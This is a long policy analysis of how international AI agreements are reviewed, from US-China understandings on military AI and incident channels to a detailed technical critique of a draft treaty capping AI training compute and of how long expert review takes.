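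Britain would not have to consult an expert before ratifying the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, plans something closer to expert review. Its government has announced that public institutions, experts and civil society will take part in an analysis before ratification, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The stated purpose is to align national law with the convention and implement it well, so the experts will probably advise on how to comply with its terms rather than on whether they are sound.

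Much of the technical detail is in a separate document, HUDERIA, which the committee that drafted the convention adopted in November 2024. It sets out a method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States may use or ignore it, and it does not need ratification. A parliament that examined only the convention would therefore miss the most detailed guidance on how to do an assessment. Keeping the method separate lets the committee improve it without asking every party to amend a treaty.

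### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi established the dialogue at their Washington summit in September. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, to mean AI.

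On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

At the time of the September announcement, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). These are partly technical questions. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese electricity network by mistake. Chinese engineers would see an attack from American servers. A message from Washington could calm the situation, but only if the company had noticed the break-in and told the government, and if Chinese officials could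 check the explanation. Experts could work out in advance how long detection would take and which records would be convincing.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was set up in June 1963 by a memorandum that took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. But the memorandum had a technical annex, which specified a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Accidents later cut the cable several times, once when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links. They had no outside review, but they had a text that engineers could check and improve.

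The November understanding about military decisions does not appear to have a written text. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and on 20 November Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin published a declaration on 19 November. It does not mention AI. Its four points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

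Bessent described the understanding in at least two ways, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would seem to forbid this automatic firing, which the second would allow.

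Neither version explains what "involved" means. An officer who approved 200 recommended targets an hour would take part in every decision but have only 18 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He also said that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that "we should do this homework" first. Technical reviewers could write such scenarios and test a draft definition against them.

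An earlier commitment was narrower and easier to interpret. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, so outside experts could read the same sentence as officials. The accounts did not bind either country or provide for verification.

### The military declaration of February 2026

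At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States and China did not. The declaration's principles include human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing.

An international commission of independent experts had published guidance beforehand, in September 2025. The Dutch government had set up the commission after hosting the first of these summits in 2023. The governments could draw on this guidance, but none had a legal duty to send the commission the draft declaration or to answer its recommendations.

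None of the review duties described earlier clearly applies to the declaration. Britain's 2010 Act covers only agreements that bind states under international law. The Australian committee and the Dutch and French procedures deal with treaties. The EU's data protection rule refers to the formal procedure for making EU agreements. The Council of Europe convention leaves out national defence, so almost all of states' commitments on military AI are in documents that parliaments have no duty to examine.

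An informal text does not guarantee wide support, either. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. The governments that stayed out in 2026 presumably thought that even a political commitment could disadvantage them. If so, such commitments deserve some technical scrutiny.

### How legal form avoids review in the United States

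Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. "Treaty" has a narrower meaning in American law than in international law, however. Presidents also make executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without that vote. By common estimates, these make up more than nine in ten of the international agreements the US has made since the Second World War. Some are based on an act of Congress or an earlier treaty, and others only on the president's own powers.

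The United States can join even a multilateral convention by executive agreement, as it did in 2013 with the Minamata Convention, which limits mercury pollution. A future president might try to join the Council of Europe's AI convention in the same way, particularly if American law already allowed the government to meet the convention's obligations.

The president has even more freedom with a non-binding understanding, because it creates no obligation for the Senate to approve. Since 2023, Congress has required the Secretary of State to send its leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly report with the texts of new executive agreements. The report must also include non-binding instruments that could have a significant effect on foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of one of the committees has asked about in writing. However, the requirement excludes non-binding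 instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, which leaves a large gap for military AI.

| Form of commitment | Vote in Congress | What Congress must receive |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | The text, before ratification |
| Executive agreement based on an act of Congress | A majority in both houses, sometimes years earlier | The text, in a monthly report |
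| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | The text, in a monthly report |
| Significant non-binding instrument | None | The text, in a monthly report, unless it falls under the defence and intelligence exclusion |
| Spoken non-binding understanding | None | Probably nothing |

The last row is uncertain. The law requires officials to put a binding oral agreement into writing for Congress, but a conversation between presidents probably does not count as a non-binding "instrument". If the United States and China have written down the rules of the incident channel, the Secretary of State may well have to report them.

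Even then, Congress would receive a finished text, and the law does not require anyone to judge whether the agreement will work. The verification report described earlier would be more useful. A limit on autonomous weapons could count as an arms-control agreement and so require such a report, but a spoken understanding with no duties to verify probably would not.

Another provision in Title 22 of the U.S. Code bars the government from taking on an obligation to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or an act of Congress. A binding promise never to use certain autonomous weapons might therefore need a vote, but a political promise to do the same would not, because it creates no obligation.

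### Speed against scrutiny

Presidents may choose informal commitments for speed rather than to avoid scrutiny. China and the United States went from planning a dialogue in May to agreeing on an incident channel in September. The Council of Europe took two years to negotiate its convention, which was still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. If an AI accident could cause a crisis between nuclear powers next month, a usable channel now is better than a carefully reviewed treaty in 2030.

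Governments can also correct an informal commitment easily. If the channel's first test shows that messages go to the wrong office, officials can change the procedure the next day.

But governments can correct a mistake only if someone finds it. The hotline's faults were obvious because a cut cable stops working. A poor definition of human involvement could go unnoticed until a crisis, when American and Chinese commanders might discover they had understood it differently. By then, both governments might also have relaxed other precautions, believing the matter settled. Nobody outside the talks can check for a poor definition while Bessent's remarks are the main public evidence of the terms.

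Informality is much easier to justify for the incident channel than for the understanding on military decisions, because officials can run exercises on the channel and fix what fails. A rule about human control needs a written definition before anyone can test it. The two governments could write that definition without a treaty and show it to a few experts with security clearances, as the United States did with the science of the test ban.

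### Washington's objection to global rules

The informal route also suits American policy. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. At the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to watch it" (VOA). An informal agreement lets his government agree on an alert channel with China without accepting an international regulator, and leaves it free to change its policy later.

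Other governments want a larger role for international institutions. In July 2026 the UN held its first meeting of all member states on AI governance, in Geneva (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries the same month (Asia Times (2026)), but "partnership" has no set legal meaning and could refer to anything from a binding agreement to a public announcement.

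On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for stronger control of the most advanced AI models. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands were among them, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified outside experts, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, separately wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

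The statement is non-binding, so no review duty applies to it. A treaty creating the new body could fall under the Australian, Dutch and EU review duties described earlier, but none of those reviewers would be well placed to judge whether the body could measure the capabilities in its thresholds or detect when a state had crossed one.

The 21 governments could fill that gap more easily now than later, because they have no draft to keep secret or concessions to protect. They have already accepted that outside experts should assess AI models before release. They could make the same commitment for any treaty they negotiate, and name the reviewers before talks begin.

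## What would experts have to check in a treaty limiting advanced AI?

No government has signed a treaty that limits the development of AI, so experts who want to practise reviewing one need an unofficial text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) provides a detailed one. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI because it expects the technology to cause human extinction. The draft treaty's fifteen articles would stop states from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

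The drafters expect states to negotiate the text and have experts review it, and they warn that many of its numbers need further study and "should still be treated only as guesses". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same warning and adds that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

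### What the draft would require

The main limits concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train an AI model. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code, let inspectors see its data, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10²², developers could train freely. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models. These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times the cap, to train V3, which was near the state of the art when the drafters were writing.

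Inspectors cannot count operations without knowing where the chips are, so the draft also controls hardware. Owners would have 120 days to place any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them while inspectors watched. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards.

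Better methods can make up for a shortage of compute, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, the design of more efficient AI chips, and methods that would undermine the monitoring. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

A Coalition Technical Body would check training plans, keep a register of chips, classify research and propose new limits. It would answer to an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China, each holding a veto. If a party had "credible evidence" that any state, including one that had never joined, was building superintelligence, it could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, a military attack on the facilities.

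### Does the compute limit track the danger?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Training compute can serve as a substitute because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it. It is an imperfect substitute because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

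If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a fixed limit C allows what would have required C × gᵗ at the start. Scher and colleagues put g at about 3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI study, illustrates this rate with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken about 1,000 two years later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 6, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies these rates to the draft's limit of 10²⁴.

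| Efficiency gain per year | What the limit allows after two years | Limit needed after two years to allow no more than at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

At the lowest rate, a developer who stayed within the limit could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. At a rate of 6 times a year, it would take about seven months. After two years, the two main estimates differ by a factor of four, and the highest estimate is 400 times the lowest.

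The true figure for a capped system could be lower than any of these. The estimate of about 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which found that efficiency doubled roughly every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of this gain may have come from developers using more compute each year, because some improvements work far better in large training runs. If so, a fixed limit would keep developers from reaching many such gains. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at once.

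Reviewers would also have to estimate how fast methods would improve under the draft's own research ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making such research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If the ban held yearly gains to a factor of 1.2, the limit would after two years allow the equivalent of only 1.4 × 10²⁴, a much smaller increase than any in the table. The success of the research ban could therefore matter more than the exact compute limit negotiators choose.

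Another difficulty is that efficiency estimates measure general ability, while the treaty is meant to limit dangerous abilities. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one capability scale and used it to estimate gains in efficiency. They acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Some of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that uses images. A skill such as breaking into computer networks could also improve faster or slower than the average, so reviewers would want separate estimates for the abilities governments fear most.

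A limit on training also does not cover improvements made afterwards. Developers can make some models more capable by letting them work longer on each problem, which uses compute but no training. Barnett and the drafters recognize this as a threat to the scheme.

Experts would also have to check that the draft's numbers are consistent with each other. By the drafters' calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored group of that size is poorly suited to prohibited training. But at the same speed it would reach 10²³, the limit for further training of existing models, in about ten weeks. Reviewers should ask whether the drafters intended that gap.

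The largest permitted group of chips would also have to shrink as methods improved. If methods became 3 times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two after two years to give the same protection. If they became 6 times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall below half a chip, and governments would be trying to monitor ordinary computers.

### Can anyone tell whether a state complies?

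Nuclear inspectors can sometimes check compliance by taking a measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable way to detect whether an AI model will do harm. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside these models, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

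Hardware is easier to verify, because chips are physical objects and only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips from its size and electricity use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes their own limit of 16. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold.

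Once inspectors have found the chips, they must check what the chips are doing. Training by current methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could restrict training by allowing only slow cables. Chips that reported their own use would make constant visits unnecessary, but the drafters expected a secure version to take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant recent progress. Where inspectors could not get enough assurance, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off.

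Verification becomes much harder after someone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy. The drafters could concentrate on training because the AI models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much AI research. Reviewers would have to check whether this is still true of the latest models. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of such research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect.

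Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research. Governments could readily set up whistleblower channels, interview researchers, use their intelligence agencies, and require employees to sign statements that their organization was complying. They would need much more research before they could reliably monitor experiments on chips or confirm what data a developer had used. Polygraph tests are available, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge and is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

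The main reason for doubt is that research can require little computing power. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half came from work that used less computing power than eight H100 chips, which is half of what the draft would leave unmonitored. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. To find out which ideas were worth using, researchers would need larger groups of chips, which inspectors would be monitoring.

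Experts should also check whether inspectors could get into suspicious sites. The draft allows short-notice inspections, and the host state must give access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus in the Executive Council, where the United States and China both sit, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has no right to refuse such an inspection, although no country has ever requested one. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would let a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections.

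The draft allows military action, so the quality of the evidence matters even more. As with the gas treaty, false alarms could outnumber correct ones, and here a single false alarm could lead to an airstrike. The draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate, but it does not define "credible evidence". The council would review each use of force, but its review could come after the attack. Experts could estimate how often each monitoring method would produce a false alarm, and recommend how many independent signs of a violation a government should have before acting.

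Much of this verification research comes from people who want the treaty. Scher and Barnett helped write the draft. They are frank about its gaps, but they believe that waiting is dangerous, which could make them readier to accept imperfect monitoring. Fujimoto and Benz did not work on the draft, but their paper concerns military AI rather than a general halt. An independent reviewer would need to retest the most important claims, especially those about the smallest group of chips governments could find.

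### Do the definitions catch the right activities?

The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, because it could include spellcheckers. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector can safely test. In practice, inspectors would rely on the more specific limits on compute, chips and research.

The line between permitted and restricted research is the hardest to draw. Suppose a hospital finds a way to train a diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual number of scans. The draft encourages medical research, but it restricts research that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train, and the hospital's method might do that too. The hospital's researchers might not know which rule applied until other people had tried the method outside medicine.

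Governments have already made a mistake of this kind with software. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among about 40 states to coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list. Scher calls this the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. The members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, and each member was to put the controls into its own law.

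They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to take or change data, or to make a program follow outside instructions. The controls applied to products for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

Security researchers objected that they needed the same technology to protect people. When they find a flaw in a product, they often write a short program that exploits it and send the manufacturer an explanation of how it works. If the manufacturer was in another country, the researcher might need an export licence to send that explanation, because it could count as controlled technology. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls and received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google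 warned that it might need thousands of licences.

The department did not put the proposal into force, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to report flaws or respond to cyberattacks, and narrowed the wording on products. The United States issued its own rules in 2021.

Correcting the definition took four years, even though security researchers could have pointed out the problem in an afternoon. Because the arrangement was non-binding, the United States could hold back its rules while it renegotiated. A party to a binding AI treaty would have to either enforce a bad definition until it was corrected or break the treaty.

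Reviewers could test the research clause before anyone signed the treaty. They might give several groups of specialists the same 200 published papers and ask each group to mark every paper as permitted or restricted. If the groups often disagreed, inspectors and researchers would disagree too, and the negotiators would know which words to change.

### What would the treaty cost?

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also admit that governments could use the tracking of researchers and chips for repression, though they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would threaten freedom more. They do not give an overall estimate of these drawbacks.

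Economists could estimate some of the treaty's costs, such as moving chips and employing inspectors. Companies could keep selling today's AI services, but the ban on designing more efficient chips would slow any fall in the cost of running them. Estimating the value of AI that nobody had built would be much harder.

The treaty's benefits depend mainly on how likely a catastrophe is without it, and experts disagree widely about that. The drafters cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey shows serious concern among researchers but doesn't measure the risk. Reviewers should therefore publish their findings on the treaty's drawbacks separately from any judgement about whether the benefits justify them, much as the weapons laboratory directors in 1999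 separated the state of the stockpile from the decision on the test ban.

### Who updates the numbers?

A limit that has to fall every year needs a quick procedure for lowering it. The head of the technical body could lower the compute or chip limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States or China could therefore restore the old limit by withholding approval.

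Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty. The requirement prevents one country from raising the limit on its own. But if methods improve while the two countries are deadlocked, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year. The online draft would make it easier to tighten the limit, because a majority of its council could approve the change.

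Negotiators could instead have the treaty lower the limit each year according to a published measure of efficiency, unless the council voted to stop the reduction. Experts would still have to agree on the measure, and an overestimate would set the limit too low and ban harmless work. A range of 3 to 60 is much too wide for an automatic formula, so reviewers would first need to find out how fast efficiency improves in training runs near the limit.

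The draft also contains an apparent drafting error. Article VIII lets the technical body change the definitions of restricted research through the procedure in Article III. But Article III omits Article VIII from the list of provisions the body can ordinarily propose to change, and mentions it only for emergencies. The online version of the draft includes Article VIII in both places. A careful reader could correct this before signature, but once the treaty was in force, the parties might have to argue about which article prevailed.

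### Who could do the review?

National AI security institutes have the most direct experience of testing advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation are both government bodies, and they depend largely on companies' cooperation to test models before release. National science academies do less testing but have advised on treaties for longer, including through the two American studies of the test ban.

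There are also two international groups. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. About 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, work on the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in 2023.

| Candidate | Mandate | Access to secret information | Ties to AI companies |
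|---|---|---|---|
| National AI security institutes | Test models and advise their own governments | Good, through government clearances and agreements with companies | Close; they need companies' cooperation and recruit some of their staff |
| Science academies | Study questions that governments and others put to them | Possible if panel members have clearances | Vary by panel; members may have research funding or consulting work |
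| UN scientific panel | Summarize evidence on non-military AI for all UN members | None by right | Members must disclose conflicts of interest |
| Authors of the *International AI Safety Report* | Summarize research on general-purpose AI, without recommending policies | None by right; they rely mainly on published work | Mostly academics; companies comment on drafts |

None of these bodies has a mandate to review a treaty. The UN panel would be the natural choice for a treaty open to every country, but it is not allowed to consider military uses, and the United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* could provide a public summary of the science, but Bengio has said publicly that he sees a substantial chance of catastrophe, so opponents of a treaty would probably question his neutrality.

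The AI security institutes have the skills to check claims about chips and models, but they are not independent of the governments that would negotiate the treaty. An academy could appoint a panel with security clearances and ask institute staff to run tests for the panel. The panel could then publish its conclusions but withhold details of weaknesses in the monitoring. The academy would have to exclude the treaty's authors and anyone with a large financial stake in an AI company, which might rule out many of the best-qualified people.

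Neither the American nor the Chinese government would accept the findings of a panel made up only of the other country's experts. The US National Academy of Sciences has discussed arms control with Chinese scientists since the late 1980s, and the two countries could use that connection to set up parallel panels. Each panel could examine the same draft using its own country's secret information, then compare its answers on efficiency, detection limits and false alarms with the other's. If the panels disagreed, negotiators would know which numbers were in dispute before writing them into a treaty.

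## How much delay does review add, and can AI agreements afford it?

Parallel American and Chinese panels would need time to examine a draft treaty and compare their answers, and AI would keep improving while they worked. Past reviews have lasted from a few months to two and a half years. But a long review doesn't necessarily delay the date the agreement takes effect by much.

Suppose the reviewers of the gas treaty start three months before signature and take seven months, reporting four months after signature. Parliament needs six months after signature for its own work. The review adds no delay if parliament does that work while the reviewers finish theirs, but the treaty takes effect four months late if parliament waits for the report before starting.

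### How long reviews have taken

The US International Trade Commission had at least 230 days, including an extension, to report on the US trade deal with Mexico and Canada. The report did not delay the deal, because the three governments were still revising it in December 2019, about eight months after the report was due. The four months that Australia's Productivity Commission wanted would have fit into the gap before governments signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The National Academy of Sciences spent about two years on its first study of the test ban treaty, which the Senate had already rejected.

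Opinions of the EU's Court of Justice take longest. The European Parliament voted in November 2014 to refer the passenger-data agreement with Canada to the Court, according to EU Law Radar's *Case A-1/15, The Canada-EU ‘PNR’ Agreement*. The Court received the request two months later, on 30 January 2015, and rejected the agreement on 26 July 2017, according to its *Press Release No 84/17* (2017). The European Commission's request of 10 July 2015 about a trade agreement with Singapore took 22 months, according to the Court's *CJEU Opinion Free Trade Agreement EU and Singapore* (2017).

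The opinion on CETA, the agreement with Canada that Schubert's commission studied, also took a long time but delayed very little. In September 2017, Belgium asked the Court about the rules that let foreign investors bring claims against governments. Cremona (2020) explains in *The Opinion procedure under Article 218(11) TFEU* that Belgium had already kept those rules out of provisional application. Most of the agreement therefore took effect two weeks after the request, while the Court spent nearly 20 months on the disputed part. Belgium had promised not to ratify before the Court answered, but other countries were slower still, and ten had not ratified by March 2026, according to the White & Case briefing *EU to provisionally apply EU–Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement pending CJEU opinion*.

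| Review | Time taken or allowed | When | Delay added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US report on the deal with Mexico and Canada | At least 230 days, with the extension | Before and after signature | None |
| Australian second-stage study (proposed) | About 4 months | Between final text and signature | Probably none for the Trans-Pacific Partnership |
| Academy's first test ban study | About 2 years | After the Senate's vote | None |
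| EU court opinion on Canadian passenger data | 30 months | After signature | All 30 months, then a new negotiation |
| EU court opinion on Singapore | 22 months | Before signature | Up to 22 months |
| EU court opinion on CETA | Nearly 20 months | After signature | None for most of the agreement |
| EU court opinion on Mercosur | Pending; perhaps 1 to 2 years | After signature | Little or none for the trade terms; a year or more for Parliament's vote |

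### The Mercosur referral of 2026

*The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement*, a note from the American Society of International Law, explains that the EU and Mercosur negotiated one treaty, which every EU country would have had to ratify, and then split it in two. The broad Partnership Agreement still needs ratification by all 27 EU countries. The Interim Trade Agreement contains essentially the same trade terms but needs only a qualified majority of EU governments and the European Parliament's consent.

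In November 2025, 145 members of the European Parliament proposed asking the Court for an opinion on the agreement before signature, but Parliament postponed the vote, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs will vote on whether to refer matter to EU Court*. The members told Eunews (2025) that Parliament's officials considered the request premature because EU governments had not yet submitted the agreement for Parliament's approval. The members replied that the EU treaties set no such condition.

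On 9 January 2026 EU governments authorized the signing of both EU-Mercosur agreements and provisional application of the trade one. France, Poland, Ireland, Austria and Hungary opposed the trade agreement, and Belgium abstained. The EU and Mercosur signed on 17 January. Four days later Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask for the Court's opinion. Parliament can keep examining the texts but cannot vote on consent until the Court answers, according to the European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur*. It had expected to hold that vote in spring 2026, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court*.

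The European Parliament's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026) raises three legal concerns. It questions whether the Commission could split the treaty and so bypass national parliaments. It also objects to a "rebalancing" clause, which lets one side seek compensation when the other's laws reduce its expected benefits, even if those laws do not break the agreement. For example, Brazil might claim compensation if an EU pesticide ban reduced its food exports. Brazil reads the clause as applying to laws made since 2019, but the Commission disagrees. Parliament's third concern is that the agreement may restrict the EU's freedom to act against a possible danger before the science is conclusive.

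The Commission did not wait for the answers. Argentina and Uruguay completed their ratifications on 26 February, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the next day that provisional application would go ahead. It began on 1 May, 104 days after signature. The US International Trade Commission gets 105 days after signature to complete its review, so a review on that schedule would have finished a day after provisional application began.

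Since 2009 the EU had normally obtained Parliament's consent before provisionally applying a trade agreement, though not for its agreement with Britain. Julian Schramm defends the new exception in Verfassungsblog's *From Capacity to Necessity* (2026). He argues that EU governments had authorized provisional application before Parliament's vote, which left the Commission almost no discretion. He also thinks the Court is unlikely to object to the split, because trade is an exclusive EU power.

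Poland sued on 10 May to annul the governments' decision and asked the Court to suspend it in the meantime. It argued that imports grown with chemicals banned in the EU would endanger health and the environment, and that cheap food would reduce farmers' incomes. On 29 September the Court's Vice-President refused the suspension because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely before the final judgment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026), the decision's possible unlawfulness could not prove such damage. Mercosur food already had to meet safety rules similar to those for EU products, the EU could take emergency measures against dangerous imports, and Poland had given no specific figures showing that farmers would go out of business.

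The Vice-President's order puts a heavy burden on anyone who wants to stop an agreement during a review. Poland applied nine days after the trade terms took effect, when there was hardly any new trade from which to prove damage. The Vice-President did not decide whether provisional application was lawful.

By early December the Court had not ruled on Poland's main case or Parliament's request. The Uruguayan newspaper la diaria's *Uruguay pidió “voluntad política” y “sentido de equilibrio”* (2026) reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said in Montevideo that the referral did not limit the EU at all and that he expected a ruling without surprises in 2027. MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026) says the opinion could take until early 2028.

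The referral has therefore delayed the trade terms little, if at all, since Parliament had not planned to vote before spring. It may delay Parliament's own decision by nearly two years, and by then members who vote no will be taking existing trade terms away from exporters. The Commission says trade in goods between the blocs grew by 18% in the first five months (The Brussels Times, *EU boosts Latin America ties as trade surges under Mercosur interim deal*), though five months of figures cannot establish how much of that growth the tariff cuts caused. Cuarto Poder's *Esperan fallo sobre acuerdo con Mercosur* reports that Šefčovič expects the early results to make ratification easier.

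### How far AI moves during a review

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by Britain's AI Security Institute, which used an 80% success rate, and by the AI company Anthropic were about four months. For 2019 to 2025, METR found a doubling time of about seven months.

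If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The table applies this to a 4-month review, the length of the Australian study, and a 24-month review, about the length of the Academy's.

| Doubling time | Growth in 4 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.4 doublings, or 2.6 times | 8.2 doublings, or about 300 times |
| 4 months | 1 doubling, or 2 times | 6 doublings, or 64 times |
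| 7 months | 0.6 doublings, or 1.5 times | 3.4 doublings, or 11 times |

If the best models can do 16-hour tasks when a review begins, and that length doubles every four months, they would manage 32-hour tasks after four months and 1,024-hour tasks, about half a year of full-time work, after 24 months. The 24-month figure is too uncertain to rely on. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and by May 2026 it had already put one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Models that can do longer tasks are also not necessarily proportionately more dangerous.

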